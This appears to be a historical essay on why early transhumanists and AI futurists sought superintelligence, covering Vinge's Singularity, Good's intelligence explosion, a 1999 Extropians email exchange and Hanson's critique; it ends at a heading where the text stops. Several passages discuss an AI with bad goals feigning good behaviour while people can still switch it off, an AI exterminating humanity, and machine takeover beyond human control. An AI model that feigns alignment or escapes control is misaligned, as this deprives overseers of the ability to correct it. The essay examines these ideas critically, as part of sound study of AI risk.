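# Why people want to build minds more capable than their own: the reasons given by early transhumanists and AI futurists

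## The people who wanted smarter-than-human minds and what they meant by them

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body and mind. Its modern form took shape in the late 1980s and the 1990s, largely on email lists. A smaller number of transhumanists argued that people should deliberately create minds more intelligent than their own, by building them in computers or by improving human brains, and that they should start now. They had little money or academic standing, but they wrote a great deal and argued about their reasons more openly than most technologists do.

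They agreed on the project much more than on the reasons for it. Some wanted a mind that could solve the problems people had failed to solve, or one that could tell them what was worth doing. Others wanted to escape death, to become such minds themselves, or to leave behind something better than humanity. Some thought superintelligence or another dangerous technology was coming whatever anyone did, so people could only choose who got there first and with which technology.

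### What they expected technology to produce

The central term is superintelligence. Nick Bostrom (2003), a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, defined it in the *Transhumanist FAQ* as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, from original science to sound judgment and dealing with other people. A chess program is not a superintelligence, however well it plays. Weak superintelligence, in Bostrom's terms, is a human-like mind that runs much faster than a brain, for example a thousand times faster. Strong superintelligence would also be qualitatively smarter. Bostrom gave the example of a dog's brain, which would not become a human intellect at any speed.

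Both the distinction and the dog appear already in Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the paper that gave this circle its other main word. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "the Singularity" for the creation, by technology, of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and for the upheaval that would follow. He listed four ways it might happen. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, the link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain directly. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The name refers to a breakdown of prediction. Once minds smarter than ours drive progress, Vinge argued, progress speeds up and includes the making of still smarter minds, and our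 old models of the future stop applying. (The statistician I. J. Good had described the self-reinforcing part of this in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion".)

An older, looser sense of "the Singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him speaking of ever-accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. This sense covers accelerating progress in general and does not require a new kind of mind. Vinge distinguished it from his own sense, in which superhuman intellect was essential. Without such intellect, he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. Someone who wants cheap energy and better medicine from faster progress does not necessarily have a reason to want a superintelligence, but that person and someone who does want one could both say that they want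 the Singularity.

Three further technologies come up constantly in the arguments. One is seed AI, an AI that starts below human level and is built to redesign itself, with each improved version carrying out the next round of improvement. In a 2001 announcement carried in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term, described it as AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and "recursive self-improvement". The plan appeals because nobody has to know how to write a superintelligence, only how to write an AI that can start improving itself.

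Uploading means moving a person's mind from the brain into a computer. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) described how this might be done. The first step would be to scan a particular brain in great detail, perhaps by putting thin slices of it under automated microscopes. The scan would then be used to reconstruct the network of neurons, which would be combined with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run on a powerful computer. If this worked, the person's memories and personality would continue as software. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive.

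Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of manufacturing things to atomic specification. The engineer Eric Drexler set it out in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His key device was the assembler, a submicroscopic machine with computer-controlled arms that would position reactive molecules so that they bond. An assembler could build almost any chemically stable object, including another assembler, so their number could grow quickly. Bostrom thought that a mature version of the technology could abolish most disease and aging, but could also lead to the rapid creation of vast arsenals. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, held that non-biological assemblers of this kind were impossible. According to Bostrom, people who followed the subject around 2003 commonly guessed that the first assembler would arrive in 2018, give or take a decade.

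These goals were connected. Nanotechnology might provide the brain scans needed for uploading, and speeding up and then improving an uploaded mind was one possible way to reach superintelligence. A superintelligence could then take over inventing everything else. So someone who cared about one of these goals usually had to form a view about the others, and about the order in which they should be achieved.

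### The lists and institutes

The Extropians were the earliest of the groups. Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to California and changed his surname from O'Connor as a reminder to keep improving, founded the magazine *Extropy* there in 1988 with a fellow student, Tom Morrow. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined "extropy" as the extent of a system's "intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement", and an Extropian as a person who seeks to increase it. The same document presented Extropianism as one of several kinds of transhumanism. Building smarter machines was only one of the Extropians' aims. *Extropy Institute information* (More, 1997) listed the uses of technology that the institute wanted to promote, starting with extending life and augmenting intelligence, and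 put AI after moving off the planet.

The magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, according to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *The Extropian Creed*. Hughes (2002) wrote in *The Politics of Transhumanism* that the email lists also drew thousands, though most Extropians never met another one in person. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post about the archive, lists Julian Assange, the economist Robin Hanson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, Bostrom, Drexler and Yudkowsky among the notable subscribers.

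The sociologist James Hughes was a transhumanist himself, but he disliked the Extropians' libertarian politics and was trying to pull the movement away from them, so his descriptions are somewhat critical. He also reports results from a poll of list participants in early 2002. More than 80% of respondents were men, more than half were under 30, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists of some kind. On average, they expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017, and only 21% expected no such event. Respondents were self-selected, but the results fit the tone of the lists.

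Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce set up the World Transhumanist Association for transhumanists of all political views, and as an organization that universities might take seriously. (Bostrom dates the founding to early 1998, Hughes to 1997.) In its declaration, the association said that advanced technology might drive intelligent life extinct, and committed itself to the well-being of all sentience, including artificial minds. Hughes counted 1,500 "basic members" in 2002. By 2005 Bostrom put membership at about 3,000, in more than 100 countries.

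Yudkowsky wanted something narrower. He was born in 1979, had no university post, and had been writing essays about the Singularity since he was seventeen. In April 1999 he started a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who meant to bring the Singularity about as fast as possible. In the announcement, *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) explained that people kept complaining that the Extropians list had too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the means to do it, and too many bad posts. He hoped to attract Internet tycoons and AI researchers. He remarked that Singularitarians seemed to have too much brainpower relative to their money, so he would require less dedication from any millionaire who showed some interest. He banned discussion of philosophy, ethics, and whether a given future was desirable in principle, so the people most set on building a superintelligence could not discuss on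 this list why they should build one. Anyone who wanted to discuss those subjects could go back to the Extropians.

People discussed that question on another list, SL4, whose first message went out on February 6, 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four" and comes from Yudkowsky's idea that people cannot think coherently about future technology that is too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, by a former subscriber to the Extropians list, describes SL4 as a split from it for people who wanted to discuss the most shocking material, above all human-level AI.

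A few months later, on July 27, 2000, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose stated in its tax filings as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's technical term for an AI with goals that are good for people and stay that way. In the 2001 announcement he put the long-term aim more bluntly, as "to directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a seed AI. In April 2004, a blog post titled *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute* quoted the institute's website, which still described the institute as devoted solely to creating the Singularity. From 2010, the purpose stated in its filings included improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology. In 2013, when the organization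 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the stated aim was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence had a positive impact, which included building one only "as necessary".

These were overlapping groups, not rival parties. Hughes (2002), in *WTA Officers and Membership*, announced a World Transhumanist Association board with Bostrom as chair and Yudkowsky as a member. More belonged to the wider body that had elected it. The same few dozen people appeared throughout these groups, and arguments were carried from one mailing list to the next.

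### The Singularitarian Principles

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), an essay dated January 1 of that year and revised in April 2001, comes closest to stating what the activists had in common. Yudkowsky defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create, through technology, a mind more intelligent than any human's, and who acts to bring this about. He treated four of the principles as parts of this definition and the rest as descriptions of what most Singularitarians happened to think. He said he had no authority to decide who counted as one.

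Yudkowsky's definition was narrower than someone else's earlier one, which covered anybody who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity in history. Under the earlier definition, a person who only expected the event could qualify, and so could most of the Extropians who answered the 2002 poll. Yudkowsky wanted the word for people who act to make the event more likely. He offered a rough scale, on which helping when a chance comes along scores 25%, looking for chances 50%, and planning and creating them 80%. He conceded that for many of his readers, activism at that point consisted of waiting for something to do.

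He was much more relaxed about what people wanted and why. They could favor only a particular kind of Singularity, see it as a means to a greater end, think it merely better than the alternatives, or help out of curiosity. He even accepted people who used "Singularity" to mean accelerating technology, although the definition refers to greater-than-human intelligence.

Yudkowsky limited this tolerance with a principle he called Globalism. A Singularitarian may have any motive, provided they are willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. He compared this to liberty. A libertarian wants liberty for everyone, whether from principle, self-interest or an astrologer's advice, while someone who wants it only for himself might as well be a monarchist. Likewise, someone who expects the first uploaded human to take control of everything, and intends to be that human, is not a Singularitarian,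 even though he is trying to bring about a Singularity. People can be "in it for the godhood" if they believe godhood is open to everyone else too. They can also believe that the first group to build an AI will control the universe, as long as they are content for some other Singularitarian to build it.

Yudkowsky wrote the rule this way partly because several transhumanist moral philosophies were based on self-interest, and he did not want to exclude their adherents. He also said he feared that people would hijack the idea for a master race. He offered as his own opinion a guess about the technology: the rule would seldom make a difference, because the forces involved would be so large that differences between individual humans would not matter and whatever happened would happen to everyone.

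Globalism is a weaker moral test than it first sounds, because it forbids private advantage and very little else. Yudkowsky accepted that a Singularitarian might expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity and go on to better things, as long as that person expected to die too. The principle doesn't require the consent of the other people who would die.

### Three kinds of reason

Because motives were left this open, people with quite different reasons could work together, and the same person often held several at once. Each reason is open to different objections.

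Some reasons are instrumental, meaning that the person wants something else, such as an end to disease, and wants superintelligence as the way to get it. One can answer an instrumental reason by showing that the means would fail, that it costs too much, or that a safer one exists. If ordinary medicine could cure old age in reasonable time, someone who wanted superintelligence only to avoid dying of old age would no longer need it.

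Other reasons are final goals, meaning that people want the greater mind for its own sake. Bostrom wrote that many transhumanists longed to have minds that would surpass today's human geniuses by as much as humans surpass other primates. A safer route to better medicine would not satisfy that desire, nor would it satisfy someone who thinks the universe would be better for containing such minds, whether or not any human benefited. Anyone arguing against these goals has to dispute the value itself or show that pursuing it would require too great a sacrifice from everyone else.

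The remaining reasons assume, as Vinge did, that someone will build superintelligence anyway. He argued that advances in automation offer such compelling economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". If he is right, people can influence only who builds superintelligence and when. Yudkowsky argued similarly that humanity could only choose whether a superweapon or a superintelligence came first.

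A person can hold this view without liking the prospect. Vinge counted human extinction among the possible outcomes and admitted that he would have been more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away. The view therefore rests entirely on the forecast. But the forecast is partly about what the people who believe it will do, so each person who starts building because they expect someone else to do it makes the forecast a little more likely to come true.

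## An email exchange of December 1999 about what AI is for

On December 12, 1999, Jeff Nordahl, a subscriber to the Extropians list, asked its members why they wanted to create an AI and what they would use it for. Over the next three days, respondents gave at least eight reasons between them. Some of the reasons were barely related, and not all of them required the same kind of machine.

### The first replies

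Robert Owen (1999), in *Re: purpose of AIs*, replied first. He described something close to the seed AI plan, in which programs would "bootstrap" themselves to new abilities. That explains how people hoped to get an AI, but Nordahl had asked why they wanted one, which Owen answered only briefly. Much of the rest was "fantasy", he wrote, made of very old dreams, and its moral value was "coextensive with the spectrum of human desire". On this view AI has no particular purpose, and people want it for whatever they happen to desire.

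Owen came back to the subject two days later in *To Jeff Re: purpose of AIs*, remarking that he had known a long "visionary thread" would follow. He traced the wish to medieval speculation about the homunculus, a small artificial human, and then to William Godwin's writings on the perfectibility of man and to *Frankenstein*, by Godwin's daughter Mary Shelley. He quoted the passage in which Frankenstein resolves to "explore unknown powers" and learns to give life to dead matter. This long history raises the possibility that some people wanted an artificial mind first and found the arguments afterwards, though it doesn't count against the aim itself, since people also dreamed of flying for centuries before they flew.

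Dan Fabulich wrote from a Yale address eleven minutes after Owen's first post and took the question more literally. Fabulich (1999) listed four reasons, with links to fuller arguments. The first was Yudkowsky's, that people should build something smarter than themselves so that it can tell them the meaning of life. Fabulich warned that he was oversimplifying, and compared the idea to Deep Thought, the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, except that this time people know what question they are asking. The second was uploading, which he counted as a special kind of AI and which many people thought was their most likely way to live forever. The third was Drexler's argument in *Engines of Creation* that people would probably need AI to work out how to program nano-assemblers to do anything interesting. The fourth was a richer "hyper-economy", an idea from Alexander Chislenko.

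Fabulich was listing arguments that he did not necessarily accept. In March 1999, in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, he had disputed the meaning-of-life argument and said he was unsure that building a smarter-than-human AI was the right course.

Only the first of his four reasons clearly requires a superintelligence. Someone who wants to live forever as an upload needs a computer that can run a human mind, but that mind doesn't have to become any smarter. Programming assemblers is a huge design job, but a program with superhuman skill at molecular design and no other abilities might be able to do it.

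### Chislenko's hyper-economy

Chislenko was a Russian émigré who designed recommendation software. *Some thoughts on multi-agent systems and "hyper-economy"* (1997), his earlier post to the list, began with the role of prices. A price sums up in one number what a thing is typically worth, and so gives short-sighted, selfish people a reason to adjust what they make and consume to everyone else's needs. But it gives little information about what the thing would be worth to a particular buyer. Buyers learn that from their own experience and by asking around, which Chislenko pointed out is how people learned the general value of things before they had markets.

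He proposed adding a second signal to the price. Computers could now process detailed data about how each participant behaves and use it to estimate how much value a given person would get from a given product. A matrix would replace the single number, with entries for the value of an object "for a purpose P as estimated by an agent A". A drill has one price in the shop, but it is worth a lot to someone who has shelves to put up this weekend and almost nothing to a neighbor who already owns one. Chislenko's own examples included films, tools, diets and insurance plans. If people bought more of what suited them, they would be better off even if the economy produced no more. Chislenko and Ramakrishnan (1998) developed the idea in *Hyper-economy*, an engineering conference paper that presented methods for combining price signals with shared knowledge of what resources are worth in particular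 situations.

Mark Crosby (1997), replying to Chislenko on the list, liked the idea but saw two obstacles. Usually only the person concerned knows what a thing is worth to them, and then only vaguely. Software could infer it from the websites people visited and the emails they read or skipped, but someone would have to find a way to use those records without compromising privacy too much. Crosby also doubted that anyone would pay to maintain such a service until it became acceptable to charge a few cents for a recommendation and there was a secure, unobtrusive way to collect the money.

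Goertzel, who knew Chislenko, gives a more extravagant version in *The Extropian Creed*. AI agents would make small payments to each other for everything, including advice about where to get advice. A shopping agent would buy its owner lettuce, and perhaps futures and options on lettuce. Scientists would earn money for their papers according to how much other scientists valued the work.

None of this needs a mind smarter than a human. Chislenko expected the first applications to include targeted advertising and collaborative filtering, which recommends things to people based on what similar people liked. He led a team that built filtering systems at Firefly, a company Microsoft later bought. By September 2000 Amazon was recommending products too, though not always well. Its system suggested *Texas Chainsaw Massacre II* when Goertzel went to buy a *Bananas in Pyjamas* film for his young daughter.

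Chislenko did hope that such a network would eventually turn into a distributed AI with some self-awareness. In *ECON: Communication, money and feedback* (1997) he was "quite sure" that any superintelligence would be a web of subsystems doing each other "harms and favors" and reporting what these were worth. But in his account, superintelligence was something the economy might later grow into, and people would get most of the benefits without it.

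### Yudkowsky's answer and Riley's objection

Yudkowsky (1999) answered Nordahl about an hour after Fabulich did, and gave AI both a goal and a purpose. The goal was a mind much smarter than a human in every domain, "from science to philosophy", so that nobody would need to argue about whether it was really intelligent, because the AI could judge that better than people can. The purpose was to take the next step into the future, the first substantial one since the Cro-Magnons, and to end human history "before it gets ugly", for example before a nanotechnological war. Like Vinge, he held that nobody could predict what would come afterwards, but he thought it was "probably better" than keeping to human minds until people blew themselves up.

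This argument compares an unknown outcome with a disaster, so its strength depends on how likely the disaster is. It also fits poorly with the reason Fabulich took from Drexler. If people need AI to do anything interesting with assemblers, that may include making advanced weapons. Some kind of AI would then come before those weapons whatever Yudkowsky does, and work on AI short of superintelligence could bring the war closer.

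Kate Riley (1999) wrote that Yudkowsky's answer puzzled her. She asked how people would know when the AI was mistaken if they always assumed it was the best judge. She also asked what he would do if it decided, out of wisdom or because of some flaw, that the human race should not exist. Would he fight it, or would he conclude that it must be right because it was smarter, and willingly die?

Yudkowsky replied thirty-five minutes later that he would die willingly, "as if it mattered". He described what he called a Power, an entity with billions or quintillions of times the processing power of the entire human race. By his definition, people did not have even the faintest chance of resisting a Power. He then imagined fighting one anyway and somehow winning. Over trillions of subjective years, his own mind would expand far beyond human limits. Once he was intelligent enough, he would decide to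 commit suicide and reinstate the Power or something like it, so his resistance would only have wasted time and computing power.

The argument works only if every sufficiently intelligent mind comes to the same decision about what should exist. If two equally intelligent minds can want different things, then the vastly expanded Yudkowsky could go on wanting to live without making a mistake. The definition of a Power doesn't help with Riley's first question either. Yudkowsky said that a mind with the stereotypical faults of a computer program would be too dumb to be a Power. That may be so, but the people who build an AI will have to find out whether their particular machine fits the definition, because it might be strong enough to kill everyone and still be wrong.

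Yudkowsky later gave up the assumption. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he separated the question of whether a smarter-than-human mind would be benevolent from the question of how to create one. In *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (December 2004), he listed "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences) as something he had been wrong about.

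### Tilley's reply

Riley wrote again that evening. She now called the notion circular, since only a phenomenally intelligent being could tell people that the AI was phenomenally intelligent. She conceded that an AI that agreed with people about everything would be useless. But if it decided to obliterate the human species, she wrote, she would be justified in calling that a bad judgment and taking up arms.

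Carol Tilley (1999) disagreed about the circularity. She wrote that many people on the list were far more intelligent than she was, but that she didn't have to take their word for it. She could confirm it by testing, by prediction and by retrodiction, which means using a theory to work out something that has already happened.

She was right about this, because it is often much easier to check an answer than to find it. A poor chess player can discover that an opponent is stronger by losing to them repeatedly, without understanding any of the winning moves. In the same way, people could ask an AI to forecast the results of new experiments, and then run them. If its forecasts kept beating those of the best human scientists, people would have good evidence that it was better at science than humans, without relying on the AI's own claims about its ability.

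The method works less well outside science. Yudkowsky wanted a mind that was also superior in philosophy, but no experiment settles what is worth doing, which is the kind of judgment Riley had asked about. People would have to reason that a mind that had been right about physics was probably right about ethics too.

A larger problem is that Tilley's tests measure competence, while Riley's second question was about goals. An AI could pass every test of prediction and still have terrible goals, and its skill at prediction would then make it more dangerous. People could also test its goals by watching how it behaves, but that evidence is weaker because an AI can fake good behavior more easily than it can fake a correct forecast. An AI with bad goals has a strong reason to behave well for as long as people can switch it off.

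Tilley offered no test for whether an AI might decide to wipe out humanity. She quoted Richard Dawkins's remark that only humans and social insects fight true wars to the death, and wrote that "one can only hope" the AI had not inherited this habit. Lacking the habit would not be enough to make an AI safe. In his March post, Fabulich had described an AI that breaks him down for spare parts, which it could do without being hostile or mistaken. The AI gives the result a positive value, he gives it a negative one, and if values are relative to the agent, both are correct. He concluded that in that case he should not support building it.

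Members of the list had already discussed whether people could choose an AI's goals. In a February 1999 exchange, *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, one member wanted to require superintelligences to respect human rights as a fundamental value. The other doubted that an AI's initial goals would keep controlling its behavior, because an AI that learned from observation and reasoned about itself would form new goals that could conflict with the original ones.

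Tilley did make one point that helps Riley more than it helps Yudkowsky. She distinguished an AI from a Power, which an AI might or might not become. If she was right, there could be a period when AIs are fallible and people can still resist them. During that period, Riley's question about how to tell when the AI is wrong would matter in practice.

### Gamma Pi, and the reasons side by side

On December 15, a subscriber who signed as Gamma Pi (1999) joined the discussion in *AIs*. Gamma Pi wrote that AI had "so many practical applications", without naming any, and then compared building AIs to sex. People have sex because they enjoy it, Gamma Pi argued, and they enjoy it because evolution gave them drives that propagate the species. In building AIs, intellectual drives replace hormonal ones, and the AIs are part of our own species' evolution. This is a plausible account of why people enjoy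 the work, but a poor reason to think it will turn out well. Evolution kept the sexual drive because people who had it left descendants, and nothing comparable has yet tested the drive to build AIs.

Gamma Pi was not worried that AIs would kill people "as we do with vermin". Gamma Pi expected people to add AI components to themselves and uploaded humans to power some of the AIs, which would blur the line between humans and AIs. Anyone who wanted to remain purely human could use the same technology to become much smarter. This assumes the improvements reach people before the AIs are far ahead.

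These posts come from some of the list's vocal members, so they don't show how common each reason was among the thousands of people on the transhumanist lists. Subscribers who found the question silly or the answer obvious had little reason to write. The posts do show which reasons people had ready when a newcomer asked. In the table, a final goal is one for which the writer named no further purpose. Tilley, for instance, argued for the "next leap" on the grounds that human evolution had lately been "boringly flat".

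| Reason for building AI | Who gave it | Kind | Does it need a superintelligence? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To learn the meaning of life | Yudkowsky, as reported by Fabulich | Instrumental | Yes |
| To live forever by uploading | Fabulich, for "many people" | Instrumental | No |
| To program nano-assemblers | Drexler, as reported by Fabulich | Instrumental | Probably not |
| To create a richer hyper-economy | Chislenko | Instrumental | No |
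| To find practical uses | Gamma Pi | Instrumental | No |
| To take the next step after humans | Yudkowsky, Tilley | Final | Yes |
| To satisfy an intellectual drive | Gamma Pi | Final | Not necessarily |
| To end human history before a nanotechnological war | Yudkowsky | Assumes that disaster is otherwise inevitable | Yes |

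## I. J. Good's argument that a smarter machine would solve human problems

Nobody who answered Nordahl set out the broadest practical reason for building a superintelligence, which is that it could solve human problems in general. Anyone who accepts this doesn't need separate arguments about assemblers, medicine or the economy. The statistician I. J. Good had made the argument about forty years earlier. In steps, it runs roughly like this:

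1. People fail to get much of what they want, such as health and peace, because of problems they have not solved.
2. They have not solved these problems mainly because they are not intelligent enough. A much more intelligent mind could find solutions.
3. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work would also beat them at designing machines.
4. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a still better one, until machines were far more intelligent than people.
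5. People could get those machines to work on human problems.

If all of this holds, people have to build only one machine that is good enough, and the remaining steps follow. Good stated the steps about machine design explicitly and attached a condition to the last one. He mostly assumed that intelligence is what people lack, and his later critics have focused on that assumption.

### What Good wrote between 1959 and 1965

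The argument first appears in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a research report based on a lecture at IBM. The lecture was mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. At the end, Good supposed that people had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, and set it to designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, and people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and no longer need to work. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he thought, was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", but he did not explain how to do this.

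In the same passage, Good argued that starting work early would give people a chance to adapt, as well as bringing the benefits sooner. He suspected that an artificial brain would be of little use until it was close to the critical size, so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. Research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, he wrote, would lengthen this transition.

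Good (1962) was more specific about the problems in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in *The Scientist Speculates*, which he edited. He expected medicine to make "giant strides every month" once machines took on the hardest scientific work. Machines with the right motivation could also make useful political and economic suggestions, which people would need because the machines would cause new problems. Eliminating disease would lead to overpopulation, and the efficient robots the machines designed would put people out of work.

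Good also applied his argument to the Cold War. If America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines could hold a summit by satellite, where they would presumably decide to merge. He called this "a possible route to world government" and wanted the United Nations to control the resulting oracle. He guessed the date would be 1978.

In a note at the end of the chapter, the editor suggested that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would take a very long time over them. His example was psychical research, where many of the best scientists had made no decisive progress in decades. The example is odd, but it shows one way intelligence can fail to help, since no mind can find out how telepathy works if telepathy doesn't exist.

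Three years later, Good (1965) gave the famous version in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He gave no argument for this claim there and soon turned to how brains store meaning. He later wrote in the paper that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that machines might solve the social problems they created as well as those "created by microbes and men". James Barrat, who wrote a book about the dangers of AI, gives some context in an extract published by Gizmodo. Good had worked with Alan Turing against German U-boats at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center. Barrat suggests that in the early 1960s, when the threat was nuclear war with the Soviet Union, Good was again looking to a machine for rescue.

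Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because those activities include designing machines, he expected such a machine to design even better ones, causing an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

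Good's proviso was that the machine would tell people how to control it, so they would not need to know how before they built it. But people can rely on its advice only if it is already honest and willing to accept control, in which case they have solved much of the problem by other means. If it is neither, it could recommend a method of control that doesn't work. The proviso therefore assumes most of what the last step of the argument has to establish.

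Good also answered an objection from the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought that if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about double the cost, something human parents cannot do.

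### What the machine would be worth

Good was unusual in putting a monetary value on an ultraintelligent machine. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100 billion pounds to the world. The machine would by definition be worth far more, so he valued it at one "megakeynes", or a million Keyneses. That is 10<sup>17</sup> pounds, vastly more than the whole world produced in a year. He doubted that anyone would invest more than a "millikeynes", about 100 million pounds, to build it.

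A millikeynes is a billionth of a megakeynes, so on these figures even a tiny chance of success seems to justify the expense. But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. Suppose the good outcome is a gain of one megakeynes with probability *p*, and the bad outcome is an equal loss with probability *q*. The expected value of building the machine is then (*p* − *q*) megakeynes, less the cost of building it. A small *p* is no longer enough, because the good outcome has to be more likely than the bad one, and a good deal more likely if extinction would be a loss of more than a megakeynes. Good did not estimate either probability.

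Good predicted that people would more likely than not build the machine before the end of the twentieth century. They didn't, but his description of it has aged well. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by reinforcement, run in parallel and handle ordinary language with great ease.

Good later changed his mind about whether such a machine would save humanity. In 1998, when he was 82, the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. Writing in the third person, he recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, called it his words "during the Cold War", and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings." Nobody read the biography out at the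 ceremony, but his friend Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat, whose extract on Gizmodo quotes it.

Good lost confidence that people would stay in control of the intelligence explosion, though he gave no sign in this note of doubting that it would happen. He blamed rivalry between countries, which in 1962 he had hoped the machines would end.

### How the argument reached the transhumanists

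Good's passage reached a new generation largely through Vinge, who quoted it in his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Five years later, Bostrom (1998) repeated its claim, without naming Good, in a draft entry he posted for the *Transhumanist FAQ*. He called superintelligence "the last invention that humans will ever need to make", because it could carry on scientific and technological development more efficiently than people could.

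Bostrom left out the proviso about docility but still addressed the danger. In his next paragraph, he asks what people can do to make superintelligences more likely to benefit humans than to harm them, and calls this perhaps the most important task the species will ever face. He wanted economists, military strategists and legislators to work on it alongside computer scientists. Bostrom thus treated Good's condition as an open research problem. Readers who saw only the slogan missed both the condition and the research problem, and a web page of Good's quotations still ends the sentence just before the word "provided".

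Yudkowsky gave the boldest version of the claim that intelligence is what people lack. In *Staring into the Singularity*, first written in 1996, he argued that problems are hard only relative to a given level of intelligence. He thought a small increase in intelligence would turn some problems from impossible to obvious, and a large enough increase would make all of them obvious.

This argument has some merit. Long division was once a specialist's skill, and a dog can't learn it at all. But a problem can also be hard because nobody has the necessary data, because no solution exists, or because the people involved want incompatible things. Mathematicians have also proved that some problems are hard for everyone. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), the physicist Michael Nielsen gave the example of Succinct Circuit Value, which no classical or quantum computer can solve efficiently.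 Even a superintelligence would not have enough time and memory to solve modest cases of it.

### Hanson's doubts about runaway growth

Nielsen was taking part in the most careful discussion of the Singularity up to that time. The economist Robin Hanson organized it because he was tired of conversations on the subject that wandered from topic to topic. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed in September on the Extropians list.

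Hanson's own comment, in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, questioned the step from one better machine to a long series of them. People who expect an explosion imagine an engineer redesigning itself to be 1% smarter, then using the extra intelligence to do it again sooner, and they assume that the next 1% is no harder than the last. Hanson thought it usually would be harder, because people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the benefit of further schooling eventually falls off. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the century, but the rise had not accelerated. Computers had made chip designers more capable for decades, yet chips were not improving any faster, because the design work had become harder too.

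A model of Yudkowsky's, which Hanson quoted on the list, makes it easier to see what is at stake. Suppose that computers as able as human researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of thinking takes them one calendar year, and the next takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

at which point the speed has become infinite. This depends on every doubling taking the same amount of thought. If each one takes twice as much thought as the one before, the added difficulty exactly cancels the added speed, and every doubling takes two years. If the difficulty grows faster than that, progress slows down, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

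Hanson pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930, but computer speeds had not begun to double correspondingly sooner. He also did not expect that doubling the number of computer researchers the following year would halve the doubling time. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant the model to illustrate positive feedback, not to be a realistic scenario. It left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought. He argued that once technology can improve intelligence, past human progress is no guide to the future rate. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific ability within five years.

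That was mostly a statement of confidence. Yudkowsky was more cautious in *Singularity Analysis*, which was already online. He expected a self-improving AI to hit a bottleneck while it could still only tune its code, before it understood its own architecture. Years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he returned to Good's paragraph and asked how much more thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He called this an open problem, whereas Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" occur.

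Hanson also distinguished a one-time jump in wealth from a faster rate of growth. If people can suddenly do certain calculations more cheaply, the world becomes richer once, and then growth may continue at the old rate. Hanson (1998) argued in a longer essay, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, that a new technology could bring much faster growth only if it greatly raised the return on the worst project in which the world was still expected to invest. A technology that makes a few laboratories far more productive but leaves most farms, roads and shops much as they were would not do this. Hanson still read the historical trend as pointing to a switch to very fast growth in about a century and a half.

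Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, suggested that growth statistics might miss what mattered. In *Singularity*, Finney (1998) imagined laboratories producing new ideas far faster than society could adopt them. Hanson replied that people had always had far more ideas than they could put into practice, and that the rate at which they could absorb changes had long limited growth.

### Experiments, money and other people

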